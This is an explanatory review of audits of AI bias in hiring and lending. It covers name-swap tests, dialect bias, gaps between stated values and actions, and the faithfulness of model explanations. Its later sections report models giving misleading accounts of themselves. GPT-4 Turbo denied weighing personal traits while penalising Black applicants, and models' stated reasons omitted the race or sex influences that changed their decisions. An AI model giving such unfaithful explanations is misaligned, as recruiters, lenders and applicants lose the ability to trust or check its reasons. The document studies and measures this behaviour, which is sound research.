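A model that scores CVs consistently can still be bad at identifying suitable candidates. Ul Haq and colleagues tested two *decision models*, which are fast and cheap to run because they choose among fixed answers instead of writing text. One of them, Laya, gave exactly the same scores every time it read the same CV. But when given one suitable and one unsuitable CV, it scored the suitable one higher only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The other decision model, JEV, did so 63% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-6 Luna and 64% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

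Even the better models did poorly, unless the dataset's labels of who was suitable are unreliable. The older models in Anzenberg and colleagues' audit scored 74% to 77% on the same measure. That audit counted candidates as suitable if they had gone on to an interview, offer or job, so its scores measure agreement with employers' past decisions, which may have been biased.

With little extra work, an auditor can test whether a model screens competently by changing the qualifications on resumes as well as the names. If removing a required licence doesn't lower an applicant's chances, the absence of a racial gap is very weak evidence that the model is fair.

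### Does human review correct the bias?

Employers often rely on recruiters to catch a model's mistakes, but participants in the University of Washington screening experiment described earlier followed moderately biased recommendations up to 90% of the time.

Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 equally qualified Black applicants. If a recruiter follows 90% of the recommendations in each group and reverses the rest without regard to race, 58 White and 42 Black applicants advance. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. To remove the gap, the recruiter would have to recognise the biased recommendations and reverse those specifically.

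Recruiters will find it difficult to detect a model's bias one resume at a time. A recruiter sees each applicant under one name and doesn't know what the model would have recommended under another. The bias may also be too small to notice. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names amounted to one extra White applicant for every 47 pairs. An employer could detect a gap of that size only by testing the model or analysing a large number of its recommendations. And if recruiters see only the applicants the model has shortlisted, they can't reconsider anyone it wrongly rejected.

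### What can we say about current models?

The two most recent audits, from November 2026, found no general penalty for names associated with minorities or women. Roy and colleagues tested four open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, with American names and the Indian surnames discussed earlier, and found little or no bias overall.

Ul Haq and colleagues found similar results for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Whether they signalled race, sex or origin with a name or stated it outright, no group's average score differed from the reference group's by more than about a third of a point out of 100. JEV's differences were about as small, at most 0.37 points, but many were statistically significant because its scores hardly vary between runs. It gave Black names 0.24 points more than White names and women's names 0.16 points more than men's. These differences are in the same direction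 as those for most of the later models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*.

An auditor would have to score each application many times and average the results to detect a bias as small as JEV's in GPT-6 Luna's noisier scores. For an individual applicant, the noise probably matters more than the bias. Adding a name or other personal detail moved between 4% and 15% of GPT-6.1 Sol's top-five candidates off the shortlist, while an ordinary rerun moved 18% off.

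These results cover a narrow range of conditions. Ul Haq and colleagues used only English-language CVs, 11 job descriptions and a few names for each group. Neither audit repeated Tan and colleagues' test of languages and hobbies on these newer models, or recreated the detailed company prompts with which Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps in older models.

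## What have audits of credit decisions found?

Lending decisions have a clear later outcome, which hiring decisions usually lack. A lender's records show which borrowers repaid, whereas people can disagree about how well an employee performs. An auditor can therefore compare the risk the lender expected with what happened, but only for the loans the lender made.

A lender could approve the same share of Black and White applicants and still charge one group more interest, so an audit that counts only approvals can miss differences in loan pricing.

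As in hiring, a small bias matters most near the cut-off. If a lender requires a credit score of 620, a 10-point penalty changes the decision for an applicant with 625 but not for one with 750.

### Early experiments with language models

*Empowering Many, Biasing a Few* (Feng, Dai and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, assembled about 14,000 cases from nine public datasets on credit, fraud, bankruptcy and insurance. Three of the datasets recorded age, sex or foreign status, so the researchers could look for bias. In a set of German loan applicants, they compared how often each model recognised good borrowers in different groups. ChatGPT's rate was 13.7 percentage points higher for applicants over 45 than for younger ones, while GPT-4's was 10.4 points lower. GPT-4's rate was also 28.9 points higher for foreign workers than for other applicants.

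These gaps are hard to interpret because neither model was good at the task. ChatGPT classified 44% of the German applicants correctly and GPT-4 54.5%, while random guessing would get about half right. GPT-4 classified 76.2% of American loans from the platform Lending Club correctly, but predicting that everyone would repay would have been right for about 81%.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) adapted the name-swap test to mortgages in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took 1,000 real American applications from 2022 and wrote six versions of each, one for every combination of two races and three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). They kept the income, debts, property value and other details the same. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo to approve or deny each version and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

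The main experiment stated the applicant's race, which a real lender's system would be unlikely to do, so the researchers also ran versions that gave only a name or a city. The table compares results for Black applicants, or those with a Black-associated name or city, with results for otherwise identical White applicants.

| What the model saw | Approval rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
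| Race stated, credit score of 654 | 13.3 points lower | 0.47 points higher |
| Race stated, with an instruction to "use no bias" | no significant gap | 0.14 points higher |
| Name only | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City only | no significant gap | 0.06 points higher |

Stating that an applicant was Black reduced the chance of approval about as much as lowering a White applicant's credit score by 120 points. The reduction was larger for weaker applications. For someone with a credit score of 654 and an average loan of $334,000, the higher interest rate would add about $35,700 over 30 years.

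These decisions contradicted GPT-4 Turbo's description of itself. When Bowen and colleagues asked whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications, it replied that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals".

Claude 3 Opus, another of the eight models in the study, gave a usable answer to 74% of the requests that described the applicant as Black and nearly all of those that described the applicant as White. When allowed to write freely, it often wrote that lending decisions should not depend on race. But when it gave a decision, its approval rate was 9.8 percentage points lower for Black applicants. An auditor who discarded the unanswered requests would miss part of the unequal treatment, because an applicant who gets no decision also gets no loan.

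All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. One of them, the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3, approved every application, so it would have passed any test of approval rates.

The researchers also checked whether a difference in risk could justify the higher rates. They matched 1,000 approved mortgages to later payment records and had GPT-4 Turbo suggest a rate for each. When the prompt left out race, the suggested rates averaged 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers, but credit scores and other risk factors explained nearly all of this gap. When the prompt included race, the gap grew to 0.68 points, and a significant part of it remained after the researchers accounted for those factors. Yet Black and White borrowers did not differ significantly in how often they fell behind on payments. This suggests that the model raised its suggested rates because of race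 itself, although the check covers only approved borrowers, and a sample of 1,000 could miss a modest difference in risk.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that applicants' observable risk factors explain most of the racial gap in denials by American lenders. The remaining gap was one to two percentage points, at least partly because of risk factors missing from their data. GPT-4 Turbo's gap was several times larger when the prompt stated the applicant's race, but about the same size when the applicant's name was the only indication of race.

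### When approval and price point in opposite directions

Cook and Kazinnik (2024), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, found that a model can favour a group in one part of a credit decision and penalise it in another. They prompted a small open model from Mistral with a scenario in which a Black or White man walks into a bank for a loan, with his credit score as the only other detail. At scores below about 600, the model charged Black men higher interest than White men but was more confident about approving their loans. Both gaps closed at scores above about 650.

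Mistral's approvals favoured Black applicants but its interest rates disadvantaged them, so auditors who looked at only one of these measures could reach opposite conclusions about the model. The paper's introduction describes minority applicants as getting fewer approvals or worse terms, which fits Mistral's interest rates but not its approvals. The researchers suggest that past lending practices reflected in the training data could explain the approval result, but they did not test this.

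They then gave five open models fuller mortgage applications, with details such as income, debts and loan size. All five charged Black applicants more on average, by 0.05 to 0.32 points. In four of the five, the gap exceeded the 0.065 points that an earlier study of real lending had found after accounting for similar financial details. Command R had charged Black applicants 0.97 points less when given only their race and credit score, but charged them 0.23 points more when given the full application.

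The gaps were mostly smaller when the application named a university instead of a race. With full applications, the models charged graduates of Howard, a historically Black university, between 0.01 and 0.16 points more than graduates of Brigham Young University. This difference may reflect religion as well as race, since almost all of Brigham Young's students belong to the Mormon church.

Cook and Kazinnik doubt that an instruction such as "use no bias" solves the problem, because it may hide a bias that remains in the model. They instead adjusted the models' internal representations of race, which reduced the differences in interest rates by about a third on average. A lender that relied on an instruction would need to repeat the audit whenever it changed the prompt or the model.

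The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Newer tests that varied only the applicant's name have found little or no gap in lending decisions. These tests include the Bank of England researchers' mortgage experiment and the lending part of Vohra and Ravikiran's audit.

### Bias before the lending decision

Lenders are more likely to use language models to read documents than to approve loans, so loan approval may be the wrong task to test. Before a lender approves a mortgage, someone has to check that the applicant's bank statements match the application, and some firms already use AI agents to help. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this kind of work.

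In one experiment, researchers added a deposit to a bank statement and asked models which deposits, if any, could be of foreign origin. The added deposit's description contained only a person's name and a label marking it as a credit through ACH, an American bank-transfer network. The models picked out this deposit in 15.7% of cases when the name was English and in 74.0% when it was not.

| Sender's name | Share of deposits labelled foreign |
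|---|---|
| English | 15.7% |
| Spanish or French | 46.4% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in Latin letters | 52.9% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in the original script | 92.4% |

The question was what *could* be foreign, which encourages a broad answer, and a name in Arabic script would be unusual on an American bank statement. But neither point justifies the results for names in Latin letters. Many people living in the United States have Spanish or Chinese names, so a sender's name is poor evidence that the money came from abroad. The models also differed. GPT-5.5 never labelled a deposit foreign when the name was in Latin letters, but it did for 70% of the names in other scripts.

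Toles and colleagues reduced the average gap between English and non-English names from 58 to 33 points by having the models rate their confidence in each deposit and keeping only the most certain answers. But a stricter filter can also discard correct answers, and on the benchmark's ordinary questions it made GPT-5.5 overlook relevant transactions more often.

The experiment used only ten personal names per language and did not measure the effect on loans. Some of the researchers work for Tidalwave, a mortgage-technology vendor that helped fund the study. Still, the experiment shows how bias could enter before anyone makes a lending decision. A loan officer who trusted the model might ask an applicant for more documents because of a relative's name. If the lender's scoring system never received that name, an auditor who tested only that system would miss this bias.

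*Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports extra scrutiny. The paper mainly audits hiring by groups of AI agents, but in an additional experiment, committees of agents reviewed 24,000 simulated credit applications. The agents had roles such as credit analyst, risk officer and borrower advocate. They scored each applicant, could ask for further investigation, and voted.

Zhao and colleagues found that, across four combinations of model and loan type, the approval gap between majority and minority applicants ranged from 1.8 points in one direction to 3.7 in the other. The agents consistently requested more investigation of minority applicants, but the difference ranged from 0.01 to 3.18 points. The study did not test whether any of these differences were statistically significant. The agents also only requested investigations and did not carry them out.

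A past layoff had a larger effect, lowering approval by 0.6 to 7.9 points and raising requests for investigation by 0.2 to 14.3 points, even though the applicant's income and repayment record were the same. This is weaker evidence of unfairness than a similar result in hiring would be, because a lender can reasonably worry that someone who has lost a job may lose another and struggle to repay.

### Judging loans by how they turned out

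These experiments all compare how models treat invented or altered applications. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) instead examines 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online lender made in 2019. The lender used a conventional statistical model, not a language model, and no person took part in its decisions.

Comparing how often each group defaulted can mislead. Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If most accepted borrowers in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the second group will default more often, even though the lender applied the same cutoff to both.

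Coots and colleagues therefore compared profits, using a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender judges risk correctly, the extra interest it charges riskier borrowers makes up for their extra defaults, so loans to each group should earn about the same return. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has probably charged that group too much for its risk.

A simplified example shows how this works. Imagine one-year loans on which a borrower either repays in full or pays nothing:

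| Actual default rate | Interest rate | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.2% | 0.98 × 1.102 − 1 ≈ 8.0% |
| 5% | 13.7% | 0.95 × 1.137 − 1 ≈ 8.0% |
| 5%, but the lender expects 2% | 10.2% | 0.95 × 1.102 − 1 ≈ 4.7% |

In the first two rows, the groups default at different rates but the returns are equal. In the third, the lender underestimates the risk, so the borrowers get a bargain and the lender earns less.

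The real loans earned 7.7% a year from Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% from White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. They earned 8.3% from men and 9.1% from women. By this test, the lender's prices favoured Black borrowers and men.

The researchers considered two other explanations for the gaps, and neither fit the results. One was that the lender was cautious and wanted a higher return on riskier loans. It did, but Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest groups, so their loans should have earned more than other loans, and they earned less. The other was that these borrowers were better at shopping around and accepting only good offers. The same gaps appeared when the researchers estimated the returns if everyone had taken the first offer.

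A more likely cause is that the lender's risk scores were poorly *calibrated* for some groups. A score is calibrated for a group if its predictions match how often that group defaults, so about 10% of the group's borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% should default. The lender did not share its scores, so the researchers built their own model from the same information, leaving out race and sex. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. The lender's own prices showed a similar pattern, with Black borrowers defaulting more often than White borrowers at any given interest rate, and women less often than men.

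Adding race and sex to the researchers' model corrected these errors. If the lender had used the corrected model, approvals would have risen by about 1.5 points for women and fallen by 3 points for Black applicants, whose average interest rate would have risen by 0.8 points. But US law prohibits lenders from using race or sex in this way.

This shows a conflict between two ideas of fairness. The lender's model had no information about race or sex, so two applicants with the same finances got the same price, and an audit that changed only an applicant's race or sex would have found no bias. Yet women paid more than their repayment records justified. To charge equally risky people the same price, the lender would have had to offer different rates to a man and a woman with identical finances. That would be disparate treatment, but leaving the prices alone could be disparate impact.

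The profit test can also miss discrimination, because a lender could reject qualified Black applicants at random and still pass if it priced its remaining loans correctly. The audit relied on estimates of borrowers' sex based on their names, and of their race based on their names and where they lived, and those estimates can be wrong. It covers only one lender, although other research has also found that credit scores underestimate risk for Black borrowers.

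### What is known about live lending?

None of these studies followed a language model's decisions on real applicants through to repayment. Bowen and colleagues came closest, but they used loans that lenders had already approved and priced, so the model's suggestions affected nobody.

Toles and colleagues drew their questions from a chatbot that loan officers already use, but generated the bank statements artificially to protect applicants' privacy. Their results therefore don't measure how often such tools misread real applicants' documents or how often loan officers catch the mistakes. To find out, an auditor would need a lender's records of the model's outputs, what staff did with them, and whether the applicant got the loan and repaid it.

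## Do the principles a model states predict what it decides?

Models tend to say that race and sex should not count in hiring decisions, but audits have found gaps between groups that differ in size and direction from model to model. Because the models' answers hardly vary, an auditor can't use them to identify which models discriminate. Auditors therefore still have to test the decisions, even though a name-swap test may need thousands of applications and asking a model about its principles takes seconds.

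Most research on this question concerns values in general, not hiring or lending. Researchers may ask a model about its values directly, for instance whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, give it a questionnaire written for people, or ask which of two abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, matters more. They then present concrete cases in which the model has to choose, and measure how well its choices match its answers.

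### Stereotyped associations in models that pass bias tests

Psychologists face a similar problem with people, who may endorse equality in a survey but treat groups differently. Their Implicit Association Test measures how quickly a person pairs pleasant and unpleasant words with different groups. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to eight models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude 3. This paper is the journal version of the study with the executive and secretarial jobs.

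In the adapted test, the model gets a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and writes one label after each word. Its score is

bias = share of the first label's words that fit the stereotype + share of the second label's words that fit it − 1

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one run with school subjects, five of the seven subjects GPT-4 gave to "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were in science, engineering or mathematics. That scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. With the labels "black" and "white", it gave all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant words to "white", which scores 1.

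Taken together, the models showed significant biases on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Some of the racial bias may arise because English speakers also use "black" and "white" for moods and morals. The bias was smaller for African names, which are closer to what a model would see on a resume.

Bai and colleagues then tested decisions. GPT-4 rejects blunt statements such as "women are bad at managing people", but when it had to assign Julia and Ben to lead two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, it more often gave Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend Black candidates and people with Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for lower-status jobs than White candidates.

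To see whether the associations predicted such decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group by about 2.7. If a model with a score of 0 made such decisions half the time, a model with a score of 1 would make them about 73% of the time. The link would probably be weaker in a real audit. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions closely mirrored the word lists, and GPT-4 had just written its word pairs when it made each decision.

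The study is also weaker evidence of a conflict between statements and decisions than its title suggests, because one of the standard tests that GPT-4 passed was itself a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions, in which it treated different groups almost equally. Its bias was clearest when it had to divide two unequal roles between two people.

Newer models can do better on the word test if they reason first. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test for 15 of the stereotypes and averaged the scores.

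| Models tested | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different OpenAI models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The Claude comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better because the researchers only switched reasoning on or off. Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative connotation of "cause", which often precedes words like "damage". This may be because some models recognise a familiar stereotype while reasoning and then apply the principle they would state if asked. The experiment covered only word associations, so we don't know whether hiring decisions would improve as much.

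### Kind words about a group, harsh judgments of its dialect

The best-known evidence of a conflict comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. They showed the models tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and versions in standard American English. The models then judged each writer without any mention of race.

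When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the adjectives the models associated most strongly with the group were all favourable, such as "brilliant", but those they associated most strongly with writers of African American English were all unfavourable, such as "lazy". The models also tended to match these writers with less prestigious jobs. They linked the dialect most strongly to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least strongly to jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English.

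Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further using people's ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives the models gave for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For people writing in African American dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a significant change. The extra training seems to have improved what the model said about the group without improving how it judged the group's dialect.

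These models are now old, but newer ones still judge people by their dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in early 2026. On average, the models judged people with Black names hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than people with White names. But they judged writers of African American English hireable 30.5 points less often than writers of the same text in standard English. Each gap had the same direction in all 19 models.

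Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily find, but not the others. If so, an auditor who only swaps names would report a slight preference for Black applicants and miss a much larger penalty for some of them. The size of that penalty is uncertain because the hireability test used only 15 pairs of short introductions, with dialect features added systematically, and included no work history. An ordinary cover letter would probably contain fewer such features.

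Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the tweets Hofmann and colleagues had used. The models again rated the dialect lower on traits such as intelligence and politeness, and the gap grew when the prompt named the dialect. This can be reconciled with the 2024 finding that bias was worse when it was hidden, because Hofmann and colleagues had asked about African Americans as a group, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labelled a particular tweet. A model could describe the group favourably and still give a lower rating to a text labelled as the group's dialect. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, also found bias against two Nigerian varieties of English in judgments related to housing.

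Such judgments may not contradict a model's principles. A model could hold that race should never count but that someone applying to write formal reports should use standard English. That principle wouldn't justify penalising dialect for a warehouse job, or calling the writer lazy for any job. To establish a contradiction, an auditor would have to ask the model whether dialect should count for the specific job.

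### How closely do general values match choices?

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, put 23 general yes-or-no questions to models, each in ten wordings, and then gave them specific choices. They measured the deviation as

D = |share of choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it|

If a model endorsed a principle in 90% of the wordings and followed it in 60% of its choices, D would be 0.30. D averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It was lower for questions about equality and fairness, at 0.20 and 0.25 respectively.

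Some of these deviations are not real contradictions. One general question was whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner. The model then had to play Peter and choose between a richer woman and a more attractive one. It could answer that most people put looks first and still have Peter choose the richer woman without contradicting itself. The question about gender stereotypes is better, but its test cases force the model to choose "he" or "she" for a nurse or an engineer. Choosing "she" for the nurse reveals little unless the model also tends to choose "he" for the engineer.

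In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models how much they agreed with 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or work in Germany. The models then chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. GPT-4o-mini had the highest average score for alignment between stated values and chosen actions, 0.56 out of 1, and GPT-3.5-turbo had the lowest, 0.18.

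These scores make the mismatch look larger than it was. GPT-4o-mini's statement and action conflicted in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or about 15%. Shen and colleagues used an F1 score, which ignores one kind of match. Here it apparently left out cases where the model endorsed a value and chose the action that expressed it. Those were probably most of the total.

*Knowing But Not Doing* compared how highly models rated values such as security, achievement and benevolence on a standard 40-item questionnaire with how often they chose actions expressing each value in everyday dilemmas. The match was weak, with an average correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For 47 people who took the same tests, the correlation was 0.41.

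The models were only slightly less consistent than people, and their average choices correlated with people's at 0.99. Either people and models depart from their stated values in much the same way, or the questionnaire and the dilemmas measure somewhat different things.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's questionnaire answers differed most from the other models' answers, with an average correlation of 0.70, but this difference in stated values didn't predict any noticeable difference in decisions. Its choices in the dilemmas had correlations of at least 0.99 with theirs.

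### The gap depends on the options a model has

The main criticism of this research is that the size of the gap between stated principles and decisions depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions. If a model has no clear preference between privacy and creativity but has to pick one, its answer may be close to arbitrary. Comparing that answer with a later decision adds noise that can look like inconsistency.

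*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the values that 24 models state predict their choices. Each model compared 16 values in pairs, then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. In some versions, the model could also answer that the two options were equal or that the answer depended on the situation. The researchers excluded these neutral answers, ranked the values once from the comparisons and once from the dilemmas, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

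| When comparing values | When choosing actions | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | Had to choose | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Could give a neutral answer | Had to choose | Higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Could give a neutral answer | Could give a neutral answer | Near zero or negative for many models |

Llama 3.1's values and behaviour did not change between the first two rows, yet an auditor could have called it inconsistent or fairly consistent, depending on whether the model was allowed to decline the first question. This objection applies most directly to Gu and colleagues, who accepted only yes-or-no answers. It applies less to the questionnaire in *Knowing But Not Doing*, where models rated each value and did not have to choose between two.

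Many models gave neutral answers so often that too few choices remained to produce a reliable ranking. The near-zero correlations in the last row therefore don't show that the models acted against their values.

The higher figure, a correlation of 0.7, is also limited because it covers only the comparisons in which a model stated a clear preference. Those preferences predicted the model's choices fairly well. But when comparing values, the models gave neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time, and the correlation excludes those cases.

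The second row is the closest to a hiring audit. A screening model usually has to accept or reject each applicant, but an auditor who asks about its principles can let it answer "it depends". In that setup, more capable models also tended to be more consistent, although only 16 models had capability scores. However, a ranking of 16 broad values doesn't show whether a model will follow one specific rule about race.

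Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into the prompt before it chose. This did not reliably bring the model's choices closer to its ranking, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

### Few studies cover hiring or lending

Researchers have very rarely asked a model for its principle about hiring or lending and then tested the same model's decisions. The clearest example is the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, in which GPT-4 Turbo denied taking personal characteristics into account but approved fewer applicants when the prompt described them as Black. In most hiring audits, researchers either never ask for the model's principle or supply one in the prompt.

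*Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how important models said each detail about an applicant was with how much it influenced their credit decisions. Claude labelled an applicant's status as a foreign worker highly important in 56.8% of cases. But when the researchers estimated each detail's influence, they found that the models relied on protected traits less than the lending policy used for comparison did. An auditor who trusted the labels would have overestimated the role of nationality. However, the labels described individual cases, so they are closer to stated reasons than to principles.

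The nearest evidence from another field is *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), which examines models' immigration decisions. The models' stated principle was that gender should not influence these decisions, but they slightly favoured women when choosing between applicants.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) is less relevant than its title suggests, because it measures how models portray the behavior of people from different groups, not how they would treat those people as applicants. Models that showed little bias when questioned directly behaved very differently depending on the group of the person they were playing. For example, most Asian characters refused to join a protest, while most Black and Native American characters joined.

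### Asking for a principle that a decision can contradict

A decision can contradict a stated principle only if the principle is specific enough to rule out particular results. General remarks about fairness are too vague to do this, as the Williams and Baker case showed.

| If the model agrees that … | … this result would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Hiring should be fair | None in particular, because fairness has several meanings |
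| A Black-sounding name should never lower a score | A gap in favour of White names |
| Two resumes that differ only in the name should get the same score | A systematic gap in either direction |
| The same cover letter should get the same score in either dialect | A systematic gap between dialects |

The question should name the job or loan, the trait and the decision. The model should be free to answer "it depends" and explain what it depends on.

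An auditor should ask a model about a rule in several wordings and report how often it endorses the rule, because a single answer may depend on the phrasing. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, rewording the prompt changed the questionnaire scores by an average of 9.3% but the decisions by only 2.5%. If the model endorses the rule in only 60% of the wordings, it has no settled principle for its decisions to contradict.

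The auditor should ask the model about its principles in one conversation and give it the test applications in another. Gu and colleagues note that a model may otherwise adjust its choices to match what it has just said. All other settings should be the same in both conversations. If the model reasons before stating its principle but not before scoring applications, a mismatch may come from that difference.

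The auditor also has to separate bias from ordinary inconsistency. GPT-oss-120b made many split decisions, but they favoured neither race overall. If it had endorsed the rule that identical resumes should get the same decision, it would have broken that rule thousands of times, but those decisions alone would not have contradicted a principle that race should not count.

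## Do a model's reasons or its internal workings show what drove a decision?

When a recruiter asks a model why it rejected an applicant, it almost always produces an explanation. American lenders must tell applicants why they refused them credit, so a lender that uses a model might want to pass its explanation on. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what influenced the decision. An explanation can be true of the resume and relevant to the job without being faithful. For example, Williams and Baker had the same military background, so it can't explain why only Williams got an interview.

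Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by changing one detail of an application and, if the decision changes, checking whether the explanation mentions that detail. They can also alter the model's internal representations and see whether the decision changes.

### Instructions, company details and silent reasons

Karvonen and Marks started from earlier studies in which telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. They took 111 real resumes of IT workers, varied the names and pronouns, and tried four such instructions. These ranged in length from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a warning that favouring candidates by race, in either direction, "risks replacing one kind of bias with another". The instructions seemed to work in the simple tests.

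The same instructions did not prevent a gap when the researchers added details about a company such as Meta, including text from its careers page. Across the tests with company details or a demand for the top 10% of candidates, average gaps reached 12 points, and some combinations of model, company and instruction reached 15. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates, and the gaps by sex were generally smaller than those by race.

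Phrases about diversity on Meta's page might have encouraged the models to favour these groups, but when the researchers deleted those phrases, the gaps stayed about the same size in three commercial models. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, by contrast, inclusive wording in a job posting made a large difference, though that study used smaller models and a different task.

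Part of the change may reflect how many applicants were borderline. In the simple tests, the open models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants, so a name could rarely change a decision. In the realistic setting, Mistral Small accepted only 40%, and it had the largest gap. The models may have had the same preference in both settings but accepted too many applicants in the simple tests for it to show.

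Asking for reasoning first removed the racial gap until the prompt demanded the top 10%. That comparison is imperfect for one of the three commercial models, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the stricter demand and the researchers replaced it with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reader commenting on the researchers' post about the paper, *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, suggested that models imitate the biased screening they expect from such selective companies. The reply called this plausible but offered no strong guess about why selectivity widened the gap.

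Karvonen and Marks then checked whether the models' reasons revealed the preference. They searched the explanations for words connected with race and sex, and also had GPT-4o review them. They found no explanation that mentioned race or sex with either method. They also examined 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed, and again found no mention.

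Some of those 63 changes may have been ordinary variation between runs, with no racial reason to report. But random variation doesn't explain a gap of 10 to 11 points in one direction, and its cause appeared in none of the explanations.

Earlier tests of faithfulness often slipped a hint into a question, such as a professor's opinion, and checked whether the model's stated reasons mentioned using it. According to the post, the rate was often about 20% to 40%. In hiring decisions, the models never mentioned race, which the post interprets as a sign that they strongly suppress any mention of it. This is plausible because the prompts told the models not to consider race. But a model could also omit race because it can't identify what influenced its decision. An auditor can't determine which explanation is right by reading the stated reasons, which are incomplete in either case.

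### Do models ever mention race or sex?

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) later found that models sometimes disclose what influenced their decisions. The researchers automated the search for influences that models don't disclose. One language model reads some applications and proposes traits that might matter, such as sex, religion or formal writing. Another writes two versions of each application, with and without the trait. The model under test then decides on both versions and explains its reasoning. The researchers report a trait as an undisclosed influence if it significantly shifts the decisions but the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

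The study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, using the same resume collection as Karvonen and Marks for hiring. Hiring decisions again favoured women and applicants with Black-sounding names, by about 3 to 5 points, without the models disclosing it. In lending, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than those from the majority religion. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant but as outweighed by good credit for the other.

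Models did mention many other influences often enough for the researchers to exclude them. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open, mentioning one race-related trait in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. On loans, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The researchers count that as disclosure, but a model could write it and still be influenced by the applicant's background. An auditor who searched only for references to race might therefore clear a biased model that never mentions race, or suspect a fair one that mentions race and calls it irrelevant.

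Arcuschin and colleagues also checked their method on a model they had instructed to be biased. The method detected 85% of the biases they told the model to hide and correctly excluded all those they told it to state. They caution that an undisclosed influence isn't necessarily discrimination, since a model might reasonably prefer clear writing without saying so.

Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured how closely biased reasoning correlates with biased answers. They gave five small open models questions about social groups from a standard benchmark, such as which of two people committed a crime when the text doesn't say. They had a larger model label each piece of reasoning as biased or unbiased and compared the labels with the answers. The correlation was below 0.6 for every model and type of bias, and roughly 0.3 to 0.56 for age, nationality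 and social class.

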